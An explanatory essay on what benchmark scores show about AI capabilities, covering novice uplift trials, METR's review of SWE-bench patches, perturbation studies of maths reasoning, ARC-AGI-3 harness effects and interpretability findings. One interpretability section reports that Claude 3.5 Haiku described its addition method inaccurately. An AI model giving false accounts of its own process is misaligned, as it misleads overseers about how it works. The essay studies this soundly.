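Adding a third group, whose members could exchange messages with a human expert, would help separate these explanations. If this group did no better than the others, something that written advice can't fix would be holding the novices back, and the result would be weak evidence about the models. If it did much better, either the models' advice was worse than an expert's or the novices used it less well. Experts could then read the conversations and judge the advice. It would also help to give the same models to trained technicians,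 who know what to ask and have practised the manual steps.

A regulator's next step depends on whether the novices were held back by poor advice from the models or by their own poor manual skill. Better models may remove the first obstacle but would help less with the second. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it cannot settle how much current models would help, but it does show that a benchmark score alone was a poor basis for estimating how much novices would gain.

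### Research and software without a novice in between

A user's inexperience matters less when an AI agent, a model that carries out many steps on its own with software tools, does the whole job. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who wrote those papers judged the results and rejected both. Repeating one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol gave much the same result, so the failure was probably not specific to one model.

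These cases support a label for research engineering and count against a label for research as a whole. Averaging the two into "AI research ability" would have hidden the difference. But there are only two cases, and researchers who have already answered a question their own way may judge another answer harshly. A stronger test would mix the agents' results with attempts by human researchers and have people who hadn't written the original papers judge both.

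Software allows a more direct comparison between a benchmark and the real work it is meant to predict. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a reported fault in a real open-source program and asks for a patch, or change to the code. The patch counts as correct if the program then passes automated tests. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 patches by AI agents. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

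METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, to avoid counting the maintainers' inconsistency against the agents. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, so METR treated 68% as full marks. An agent with 34% of its patches approved would therefore score 50%. After this adjustment, agents' scores were still about 24 percentage points lower than on the benchmark.

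The reason reviewers rejected a patch affects which labels its score supports. If the patch passes the tests but doesn't fix the fault, the model got credit for a fix it did not make. If the patch fixes the fault but is badly written, the credit for the fix is correct, and only a broader label such as "good software engineer" overstates the model's ability. METR's reviewers found problems of both kinds.

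METR does not claim that the rejected patches show a fundamental limit on the agents' abilities. Human contributors usually receive a maintainer's comments and can revise their work, whereas these agents had one attempt and no comments. Some might have fixed a badly written patch if told the project's conventions. A company that lets agents revise their work could therefore expect more usable patches than METR's figures suggest, but it would have to account for the maintainers' time.

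## What happens when the questions or test conditions change

In 2018, researchers reported on a neural network that was very good at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones. According to *Jagged Intelligence* in The Yale Review, the network relied partly on rulers, which often appeared in the training photographs of malignant lesions but not in those of benign ones. Such a network will keep classifying lesions well as long as doctors keep photographing them in the same way. A better test is to add a ruler to a photograph of a harmless mole, because the ruler shouldn't change the answer of anyone who can recognise cancer.

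Testers can test other capability labels in the same way. They change something that should be irrelevant to the ability, keep everything else the same, and see whether the score changes. A lower score counts against the label only if the change was irrelevant and the drop is too large to be due to chance, and both conditions have proved hard to meet.

### New names and numbers in school problems

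In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tried this with GSM8K's school mathematics problems, turning 100 of them into templates and generating 50 new versions of each. In a template made from the pencil problem, for example, the numbers of boxes and pencils would vary, but the solver would always have to multiply and then subtract.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview. For 21 of them, the score on the original problems was towards the upper end of the range of scores on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names, though the drop was negligible for GPT-4o. The researchers suspected that some of the original problems had been in the training data. They also hypothesised that the models were incapable of genuine logical reasoning and were copying reasoning steps from their training data.

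They also grouped the new problems into 50 sets of 100, with one version of each problem in every set. The gap between best and worst scores was more than 12 points for Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, and about 15 points for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. A model with an 80% chance of solving each problem would typically have a gap of about 18 points. The gaps show that the models solved some versions of some problems and failed others, but they don't show that the mistakes were more than occasional.

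The largest drops came from adding a clause that looks relevant but isn't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He still has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, and a model that subtracts the small ones gets 185. Clauses like this lowered scores by up to 65%. The drops persisted even when the models were first shown several solved examples of the same question.

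### A second look at the drop

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with new names and numbers on 20 of the 25 models, leaving out OpenAI's. They used a statistical model that allows some templates to be harder than others. The difference between the original problems and the new versions was statistically significant for only eight models.

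This narrows the original claim but does not refute it. If the changes had no effect, about one model in 20 would still pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance. With only 100 original problems for comparison, the study could easily miss a small drop in the other twelve models.

Długosz and colleagues also found that the new problems contained larger numbers. To test whether this affected the results, they scored each problem by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers, so each extra digit adds about one. The pencil problem, with 17, 48 and 129, scores 1.23 + 1.68 + 2.11 = 5.02. After they adjusted for this score, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. Mirzadeh and colleagues had chosen similar ranges of numbers because they wanted to test reasoning rather than arithmetic, but the match wasn't close enough.

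This also weakens the evidence from 21 of the 25 models doing better on the originals. All the models answered the same 100 originals, so the 21 results are not independent confirmations. If those problems happened to have easier numbers, most of the models would do better on them for the same reason.

### Changing the prompt to find the cause

Długosz and colleagues then tried to find out why the eight models did worse. The original prompt contained eight solved problems, and the researchers rewrote the solutions in four ways. Two versions used ordinary language, one plain and one under the headings "Given", "To find" and "Solution". The other two were short computer programs, one plain and one structured, so that the computer rather than the model did the arithmetic.

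| Model | Prompts with a significant drop on new versions | Suggested cause |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Original and plain language | Losing track of which number belongs to what |
| Phi-2 | Original and both kinds of ordinary language | Arithmetic with large numbers |
| Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B | Original only | Patterns learned in training |
| Llama-3-8B | Original only, but with many empty answers in ordinary language | Following an unfamiliar format while solving the problem |

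Phi-2 is the clearest case because its drop disappeared when a computer did the calculations, so "bad at arithmetic" fits its results better than "can't reason". Mirzadeh and colleagues had proposed that language models in general rely purely on learned patterns, but only Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B seemed to do so.

These diagnoses are tentative. A drop that is significant with one prompt and not with another may be almost the same size with both. For Phi-3.5-mini, the drop was barely significant with one of the program prompts (*p* = 0.0495, against a threshold of 0.05). Długosz and colleagues say that confirming the causes would require looking inside the models. They tested only older models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and they did not repeat the test with irrelevant clauses.

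### Newer models

Researchers have tested newer models with similar changes, but mostly in small studies. *INDUCTION* (2026) ran a pilot on 30 formal logic problems, replacing every symbol with a nonsense word, so that *P* became "Foo" and *Q* became "Bar". GPT-5.2 went from 20 right answers to 22, and Gemini 3 went from 12 to 10. Changes of two answers in opposite directions are consistent with chance. The pilot is too small to show that names make no difference, but it makes a large drop in accuracy unlikely.

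Irrelevant information still lowered the scores of some models from 2025. *DAGGER* (2026) added it to word problems in Bangla. A small version of Qwen 2.5, with 3 billion parameters, fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set of problems. Models that reason at length before answering did better but still lost 14 to 20 points, and they wrote about five times as much text. The most disruptive details were quantities belonging to another person or thing in the story. *BanglaMATH* (2025) also concluded that two larger models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, were not very robust to irrelevant details.

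Some of these failures may be due to ambiguous questions. Suppose a baker makes 60 rolls, four of them burnt, and the question is how many bags of four she can fill. If the tester added the burnt rolls as a distraction, the official answer is 15. But a pupil may reasonably assume that the baker won't sell the burnt rolls, and answer 14. The kiwi problem is clearer, because small kiwis still count towards the total.

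*Lost in the Noise* (2026) tries to avoid this by instructing the model that writes its distracting passages not to change the right answer, but someone still has to check that the answer is unchanged. Leading models of early 2026 seem to lose little or no accuracy when a clause is plainly irrelevant, but much more when it is ambiguous, like the one about the burnt rolls. For those models, a large drop may depend more on how they interpret a question than on whether they can reason.

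### Additions disguised as sentences

De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Deception*, avoided this ambiguity by telling the models exactly what to do. Each prompt gave a table that replaced the ten digits, the plus sign and the equals sign with new symbols, and asked the model to do an addition written in them. In one prompt, "what" stood for 3, "is" for 4, "the" for 8, "capital" for 2, "of" for 5 and "France" for the plus sign. The addition 34825 + 6071 = then read "what is the capital of France , answer in one word". The right answer is 40,896, not "Paris".

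At the first level the symbols were meaningless strings of letters. At the second they were random words, and at the third they formed a statement. At the last two they formed a request, either for a longer text or for a one-word answer. Each level had five additions, and each of the four models did every addition ten times. This table gives the share of right answers:

| Symbols | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek v3 | DeepSeek r1 |
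|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless letters | 94% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Random words | 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Statement | 82% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Request for a longer text | 60% | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| Request for a one-word answer | 40% | 94% | 88% | 40% |

The sums were equally hard at every level, so the meaning of the words seems to have interfered with the arithmetic. GPT-4o always attempted the addition, even when the sentence was a question, but got fewer and fewer sums right. Only the two reasoning models, o1 and r1, sometimes answered the sentence instead of adding. De Leeuw and colleagues suggest that repeating the misleading words in written reasoning may make a model more likely to respond to their meaning.

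They conclude that language models have no genuine reasoning capacities. That is hard to reconcile with the results for o1, which made no mistakes at the first four levels. At the last level, it answered the sentence in 6% of cases and got every addition it attempted right. Its success rate there is therefore 100% if we exclude non-attempts, as Harding and Sharadin recommend. The same correction gives r1 a success rate of only 54%.

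The identical figures for GPT-4o and r1 at the last four levels also need an explanation, because the two models come from different companies and behaved differently in other ways. If the 50 answers at each level were independent, two equally good models would match at all four levels about once in 10,000 tries. Repeated answers to the same prompt are probably not independent, which makes a match more likely, but an error in the table is also possible.

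Each level has only five sentences, so one awkward sentence can lower a score by 20 points. De Leeuw and colleagues acknowledge that the phrase "answer in one word" might itself have a large effect. It may, for instance, have discouraged a model from writing out its working. They also tried some of the requests on a newer model, o3, and give one example, in which it attempted the addition but answered 9496. One example is weak evidence about o3, and none of these models was still a leading model in late 2026.

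### Are these failures of ability?

A model that can add should be able to do so even when the plus sign is called "France". Mirzadeh and colleagues and De Leeuw and colleagues would say that the name matters because the model works from patterns in its training data, and familiar words activate the wrong patterns. On this view, the earlier high scores came from questions that happened to fit the patterns, much as the skin-lesion network's high scores came from photographs that happened to include rulers.

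One reply is that people get distracted too. In the Stroop test, people are slower to name the colour of ink when the ink spells the name of another colour, and nobody concludes that they can't recognise colours. Długosz and colleagues compare Llama-3-8B's empty answers to how people do worse when they perform two tasks at once. But the reply works only if people fail on similar questions to a similar extent, and De Leeuw and colleagues did not test people on their additions. Someone with a pencil would probably translate the symbols one at a time and usually get at least half of the sums right.

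Another reply is that performance differs from competence. The linguist Noam Chomsky used these terms to distinguish what speakers know about their language from what they say, which also depends on memory, attention and tiredness. Someone can lose track of a long sentence without forgetting the grammar. Similarly, a model might be able to do the sum but get it wrong when the prompt is confusing.

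Jo and Wilson describe a family of statistical models that makes this idea precise. Each question requires certain skills. A test-taker who has all of them fails with a "slip" probability *s*, and one who lacks some of them succeeds with a "guess" probability *g*. Suppose that *s* is 0.1, *g* is 0.2, and before the test we think an AI model is equally likely to have the skills or lack them. It solves three out of four versions of a problem. The probability of this pattern is 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.073 if the model has the skills and 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.006 if it doesn't, so the chance that it has them is now 92%. If it had solved only one version out of four, the chance would be under 1%.

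This calculation assumes that slips are independent. If the word "France" always leads to a wrong answer, asking ten times provides no more evidence than asking once, and "slip" is a poor word for the error. The appeal to competence can also excuse any failure. If the claimed obstacle is specific, testers can check the claim by removing the obstacle and seeing whether the model succeeds. Phi-2 passed a test of this kind when a computer did its arithmetic.

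### A theory of capability

Jo and Wilson think that disputes like this one persist because evaluators seldom say what they mean by capability. Their position paper asks evaluators to state a theory of it before they interpret a score. The simplest theory adds a random error *ε* to a model's true success rate *θ*, so that errors cancel out over many questions. Jo and Wilson object that the errors of AI models often aren't random, because a particular wording can push a score up or down every time. They therefore add another term:

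*φ<sub>i</sub>* = *θ<sub>i</sub>* + *s*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) + *ε<sub>i</sub>*

where *φ<sub>i</sub>* is the score on question *i*, *x<sub>i</sub>* is its wording and *s*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) is the shift that the wording causes.

Suppose a model's true success rate on a question is 70%, averaged over three equally common wordings that shift the rate by +15, −5 and −10 points. If the benchmark uses only the first wording, the model will score about 85%, however often the tester repeats the question. Adding more questions may not help either, because if the same team writes them all in a similar style, the shifts may mostly go in the same direction.

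The theory assumes that the shifts average to zero over all the natural wordings of a question. Without this assumption, nobody could tell a capable model from a less capable one that got favourable wordings. The theory in effect defines capability as average success over the ways people would naturally ask, which suits the dispositional reading. But nobody knows how often people would use each wording. Jo and Wilson recommend approximating this with many rewordings, and accept that the evaluator has to decide how to generate them.

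The average is also not always the figure people need. It is useful to a company running a help desk, because customers will phrase the same question in many ways. Someone worried about a model's help with pathogens would want to know the 85% figure, because a determined user will keep trying until one wording works.

Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models on eight tasks, with 20 rewordings of each question. For example, "Which word has more letters" became "Which of the two words […] is longer". Scores on the original wording differed from the average over rewordings by up to 15 points, in either direction. On the causal judgement task, a smaller Qwen model beat a larger one with the original wording but lost to it with the rewordings, and the same happened with two Gemma models. Scores for GPT-4.1 and its smaller version changed less, by up to 8 points on a film recommendation task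 and somewhat more on graduate-level science.

Rewordings can also introduce errors. One sample question in the paper asks whether "beer" or "wear" rhymes with "declare". The reworded version offers "bear" or "wear", both of which rhyme with "declare". If the test data contain the same mistake, some of the shift on that task comes from a faulty question rather than the model's sensitivity to wording.

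The choice of theory also affects which ability a failure is attributed to. Jo and Wilson first assumed that recommending films draws on social reasoning, so models that did badly got low social reasoning scores. They then applied a theory that also included world knowledge to the same answers. Some of the failures could now be attributed to ignorance of films, and the estimates of social reasoning rose markedly.

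### One model and two harnesses

Besides wording, settings and context can shift a score, and Jo and Wilson's fuller equation adds terms for both. These effects can be large. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the model on the same day in September 2026, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The organisation ARC Prize builds tests of how well AI models cope with unfamiliar problems. Its ARC-AGI-3 test consists of simple puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need, so Astra's score of 62.7% is not the share of games it solved.

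Both scores come from the same model playing the same games, but in different harnesses. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it condenses the earlier part of long conversations, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through before it acts.

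| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap between them is 36 points at "max" and 45 at "high". More effort mostly raised scores in the Standard harness, although "none" did better than "low". In the other harness, effort made almost no difference, partly because the scores had little room to rise. Keeping the earlier reasoning was also cheaper, as the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000.

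OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game anew each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. This is a developer's account of its own model, but ARC Prize's results for Astra are consistent with it.

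### Which score to compare

ARC Prize considers the Standard harness the fair way to compare companies' models because it gives every model the same minimal interface. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cites the 99.9% score and claims that the model "saturates" the benchmark. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people then compared 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

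A customer may care more about the higher score. OpenAI says its products keep the model's reasoning and use compaction, and it recommends testing models the same way. ARC Prize replies, in effect, that a future general intelligence should manage with its own notes. Both positions are reasonable, and ARC Prize now publishes both scores. The two scores measure different things, much as METR's three time horizons for Sol did.

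On Harding and Sharadin's account, the harness is a background condition, so the ability to solve these games belongs to Astra's parameters rather than to the whole system. On this view, Astra had the same capability in both tests but showed less of it with the Standard harness. The design of the Provider Adapter harness supports this view, because it contains no knowledge of the games and only gives the model back its own earlier work, which people solving a puzzle normally remember. One could still object that deciding what to write down is part of solving a long problem, and that this harness spares the model from having to do it well.

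Sol's results also suggest that a harness that gives a model good memory isn't enough to solve the games. With its reasoning kept and compaction on, Sol scored only 38.3%, while Astra scored 98% or more with the same kind of help. The comparison is rough, because Sol played the public games and Astra played a less public set.

The boundary is harder to draw when the model can build tools. In a third harness, called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat, and a third to predict where the patrols would move. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together, and notes that its human testers couldn't run code. But Astra wrote these tools itself while learning the game, unlike a calculator that someone hands to a model. A company that lets Astra run code can expect it to have such tools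 at work. The other two scores are more relevant to companies that don't.

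## What studies of model internals have found behind the labels

Researchers would have to look inside the models to confirm the causes of failure that Długosz and colleagues suggested. A language model passes a text through a series of layers, and each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations, which later layers use as input. Researchers can record all of these numbers and change any of them, which nobody can do with a human brain, but it is harder to work out what the numbers mean.

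### Reading, changing and tracing activations

A probe is a small program that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's activations. For example, they could record the activations while the model processes a thousand passages, half of them in Spanish, and look for a weighted sum of the activations that is high for Spanish and low for the rest. If the sum also works on new passages, the activations contain information about the language, but the model may not use that information.

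To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers remove a pattern from its activations (ablation) or replace it with one from another prompt. If replacing the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" changes the model's answer, the answer depended on that pattern. A large change can also alter the answer by pushing the network into a state it never normally reaches, so careful researchers compare the result with the effect of random changes of the same size. If changing a part has no effect, that is weak evidence that the part does nothing, because another part may have compensated.

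Circuit tracing combines many such steps to follow a computation from input to output. It reveals the most about how a model gets its answer, but it takes a lot of work, and a traced circuit usually covers only part of the computation on a narrow set of prompts.

### Small networks that add on a clock

Researchers' most complete accounts are of tiny networks that do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour dial. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (2023) describes how Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed one of these networks and found that it turned addition into rotation around a circle.

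This method is now known as the Clock algorithm. Each hour is 30° from the next, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Together they make 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine, and combines them with formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

For 8 and 6 this gives (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5, which is the cosine of 60°. A similar formula gives the sine.

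*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that very similar networks often use a different method, the Pizza algorithm, which averages the two positions. For example, 8 and 6 add up to 2 on the dial, and the point halfway between them is in the direction of 7. Any two numbers that add up to 2 have their midpoint on the line through 7 and 1. Each of the twelve answers has its own line through the centre of the dial, like the cuts in a pizza, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is on.

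This fails for 10 + 4, because 10 and 4 are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre, which is on every line. With an odd number of hours, such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite ones still give a weak signal. *The Clock and the Pizza* reports that networks often run several imperfect copies of the algorithm in parallel. If the copies space the numbers differently, they can compensate for the pairs on which another copy's signal is weak.

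The algorithm a network learned depended on its width and on how strongly it used attention, the operation that combines information from different parts of the input. Some networks learned more complicated methods. A network using either of the two algorithms can get every sum right, so its score on a benchmark of clock sums would not show which one it used.

A network's method can also change while its score stays the same. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), Nanda and colleagues divided training into three phases, in which the network first memorises the training sums, then forms a circuit that can add, and finally removes the memorised answers. The network would get full marks on a test of the training sums throughout the last two phases.

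Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, found a related effect in small image generators. They trained a model on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for a small blue one, which it had never seen. At one stage of training, the model drew the wrong thing when prompted but drew a small blue circle when the researchers changed its activations. Prompting worked only later in training, so Park and colleagues conclude that the model had the capability before prompts could bring it out. The intervention may instead have supplied what the model was missing, much as a very detailed prompt can teach a task rather than reveal an existing ability. Still, the study shows that a model can have learned much more than its low scores suggest.

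Ordinary multi-digit addition seems less uniform, even within one small network. *Clustering and Alignment* also reports that Philip Quirke and Fazl Barez found separate streams of computation for different digits, with different algorithms for different positions. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) then copied the relevant parts of a six-digit addition network into a larger network and trained it mostly on subtraction. The larger network answered accurately and used the copied circuits for both addition and subtraction. This is good evidence that the circuits are real parts of the network, but they are not specific to addition.

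### How language models add

In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues looked for an addition algorithm in Llama 3 8B and found what they called a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons responded to simple patterns, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and raised the probability of answers that fitted the pattern. For 347 + 285, one neuron might favour answers between 600 and 650 and another those ending in 2. That leaves 602, 612, 622, 632 and 642, and a few more rules could pick out 632. They found that such combinations explained most of the model's accuracy.

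The same model's mistakes also suggest that it stores numbers as digits rather than as sizes. In another study, researchers asked it to compare pairs of numbers below 1,000 that differed in only one digit. It was right 94% of the time when the units differed and 92% when the hundreds differed, whereas someone who pictured the numbers on a line would find a difference in the hundreds much easier to judge. When the model added several numbers, its wrong answers tended to be close to the right ones in their digits rather than in size. If the right answer was 632, for example, 732 would be a more typical mistake than 629.

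In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model worked along several paths at once:

- A rough path combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" and produced "near 92".
- An exact path combined a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and produced "ends in 5".
- The two results together gave 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

We would expect answers such as 91 or 94 if the exact path failed, and answers such as 45 or 75 if the rough path failed. Unlike the school method, neither path carries a 1 from the units to the tens, because the rough path already puts the sum in the nineties.

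When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the researchers had traced a different one. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. A model's account of how it got an answer is therefore poor evidence of the mechanism it used.

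The best evidence that the label "can add" refers to something inside this model comes from texts with no written sum. The pattern for "6 plus 9 ends in 5" was also active when the model completed an academic citation. The journal was in its 36th volume and had started in 1960, so the year had to be 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the pattern with the one for "9 plus 9", the model wrote 1998. The "6 plus 9" pattern was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict when an observation would end.

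These traces are incomplete. Elsewhere in the same work, the researchers often had to push patterns far beyond their normal strength to change the model's behaviour, which they took as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

### Unspoken steps in reasoning

"Reasoning" covers much more than sums, and nobody has traced a circuit for all of it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something that many kinds of reasoning might share. They measured how a small change in a model's activations affects what it writes later, and averaged the effect over a thousand prompts:

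*J<sub>ℓ</sub>* = average of ∂*h*<sub>final, *t′*</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>*ℓ*, *t*</sub>

where *h*<sub>*ℓ*, *t*</sub> is the activations at layer *ℓ* and position *t* in the text, and *h*<sub>final, *t′*</sub> is the activations in the last layer at the same position or a later one. For any set of activations, this gives a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to write, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call the method the J-lens, and call the part of the activations that it picks out the J-space.

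In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the J-lens, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps of this kind produced the answer that fit the new concept in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

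The model seems to have used the animal to find the number, because swapping the animal took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer did. It is therefore less likely that the "spider" pattern already contained some of the "8" and the researchers had simply swapped the answers. Opus 4.5 showed a similar order when it worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. In the J-lens, 21 ranked highest at first, then 42, and finally the answer, 49.

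The model can also use the same pattern to answer different questions. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed its answers about the capital, the language and the continent. In 192 such trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap worked 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. The swap worked worst for number words. The model may do arithmetic with small numbers elsewhere, or the J-lens may not match the way the model stores them.

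Another experiment shows that a probe can find information the model doesn't use for the task at hand. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens whatever the task was. Replacing it with "French" changed the model's answer when the task was to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to do so.

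Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten strongest J-lens patterns at each position across a band of layers and tested Sonnet 4.5 on 14 tasks. They left in the patterns for any word the model was about to write.

| Effect of the strongest ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or no change | Multiple-choice questions (MMLU), odd one out, finding an answer in a passage, judging sentiment, judging grammar |
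| Score well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5 | Two-step questions, analogies, decoding a cipher, translation, summaries, trivia questions (TriviaQA), writing sonnets |
| Depends on the instructions | GSM8K: much less damage when the model writes out its working than when it answers directly |

Removing the J-space, a shared resource that carries unspoken steps, ruins performance on two-step questions but leaves grammar intact. This is roughly what someone who thinks "reasoning" names a real capability would hope to find. But the affected tasks do not match the usual labels. Translation and sonnet writing suffered, though few people would call them tests of reasoning, while odd-one-out puzzles did not. On the same GSM8K school problems, a "mathematical reasoning" score can depend heavily on the J-space under one set of instructions and much less under another. Gurnee and colleagues suggest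 that written working takes the place of the internal workspace.

The answer format may also explain some of the pattern. The five tasks on which performance held up mostly involve choosing, classifying or copying an answer, while most of those on which it fell require the model to produce something new. For example, TriviaQA and MMLU both test knowledge, but only MMLU offers a list of answers. Format can't explain the spider result, because the researchers changed one concept and the model gave the answer that the new concept implied.

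In its summary of the study, Anthropic writes that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" without the J-space. That label is much broader than 14 tasks can support, and the model could still solve many GSM8K problems if it wrote out its working. The method also has known gaps, such as the basic J-lens finding only concepts that correspond to a single text fragment. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own models, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

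### Predicting success before the model answers

If a model's activations reflect how well it will do on a question, researchers should be able to use them to predict its success before it writes anything. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes to predict success from the activations at the end of the question. The table gives their results on mathematics problems for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, at three levels of reasoning effort. The model answered each problem five times and was scored on its most common answer.

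| Reasoning effort | Right answers | AUC of a weighted sum | AUC of a small neural network | AUC from the words of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

At every level of effort, the activations predicted success better than the words of the question. But as effort increased, the model solved more problems and a weighted sum of the activations became worse at predicting which ones. A small neural network recovered much of this loss at high effort, so some of the information seems to have been in the activations in a form that a weighted sum can't capture.

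It did not help in a second test, in which the probes predicted how often the model would solve each of 2,975 competition problems. The weighted sum's correlation with the true success rate fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.40 at high effort, and the neural network's fell from 0.44 to 0.11. The weighted sum predicted how hard people find a problem much more accurately, with a correlation that stayed at 0.83 or 0.84. At higher effort, the model had a stronger tendency to write more on problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably.

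Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that extended reasoning changes how difficulty is represented inside the model. This may be right, but predictions from the words of the question, which don't use the activations, also got worse, so the remaining failures may have been harder to predict by any method. There were also few failures to predict. One of the three test sets behind the first table has 30 problems, and the model at high effort solved 28 of them, so its AUC on that set depends on two failures. Success may also depend on a slip or a lucky idea during a long piece of reasoning, which no probe can detect before the reasoning starts.

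Lugoloobi and colleagues could still use the probes to send each problem to a model likely to solve it cheaply, and so matched the best model's accuracy on one set of mathematics problems at about 70% lower cost. But a realist needs more than a probe that predicts success, because it may detect how hard a question is for the model without detecting anything that helps the model solve it. The researchers trained separate probes for mathematics and code and did not test whether a probe for one works on the other, so the study provides no evidence that a single signal of "reasoning ability" underlies both.

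### Many mechanisms behind one label

A single function can have many mechanisms, as when a wind-up watch and a quartz watch both keep time. Philosophers call this multiple realisation, and it is the usual reply to anyone who concludes from the arithmetic studies that "can add" names nothing because different networks add in different ways. Hilary Putnam made the idea famous in the 1960s by arguing that an octopus could be in pain even if its nervous system had little in common with ours.

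Jaegwon Kim argued in 1992 that a word covering several different kinds of thing may not support generalisations. His example was jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If every piece of jade we had tested was jadeite, we would learn little about nephrite from the results.

If a Clock network and a Pizza network get every sum right, "adds on a clock" is true of both and predicts all of their answers. But if noise disturbs their activations, the Pizza network should make more mistakes on numbers that are nearly opposite on the clock, and studying the Clock network would not have led us to expect this. So the label generalises well from one network to the other for some purposes and badly for others. A difference in mechanism matters only if it affects the cases in which people use the label.

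A label can also cover several mechanisms inside a single model. Llama's arithmetic rules may be as independent of one another as Kevin's memory for vases and his eye for wear. If researchers could remove the rules for sums between 600 and 650 without affecting the rest of its addition, "can add" would cover many separate things in that model, and success in one range would be weaker evidence that it can add in another. Haiku's two paths are closer to parts of one ability, because the model needs both for the same sum.

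A list of mechanisms doesn't show whether a label names one capability. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly compares a complete catalogue of circuits to an engine's parts list, which doesn't explain how the engine works.

### Whether a mechanism makes the label idle

Some critics instead conclude from studies of mechanisms that a language model doesn't really reason, because it is "just" multiplying matrices or predicting the next fragment of text. They argue that if this already explains the model's answer, calling it "reasoning" adds nothing to the explanation.

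In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) set two conditions for using a lower-level explanation to reject a label. The explanation must compete with the label, so that anyone who accepts one has to reject the other, and it must be the better explanation. They think both conditions are harder to meet than critics assume.

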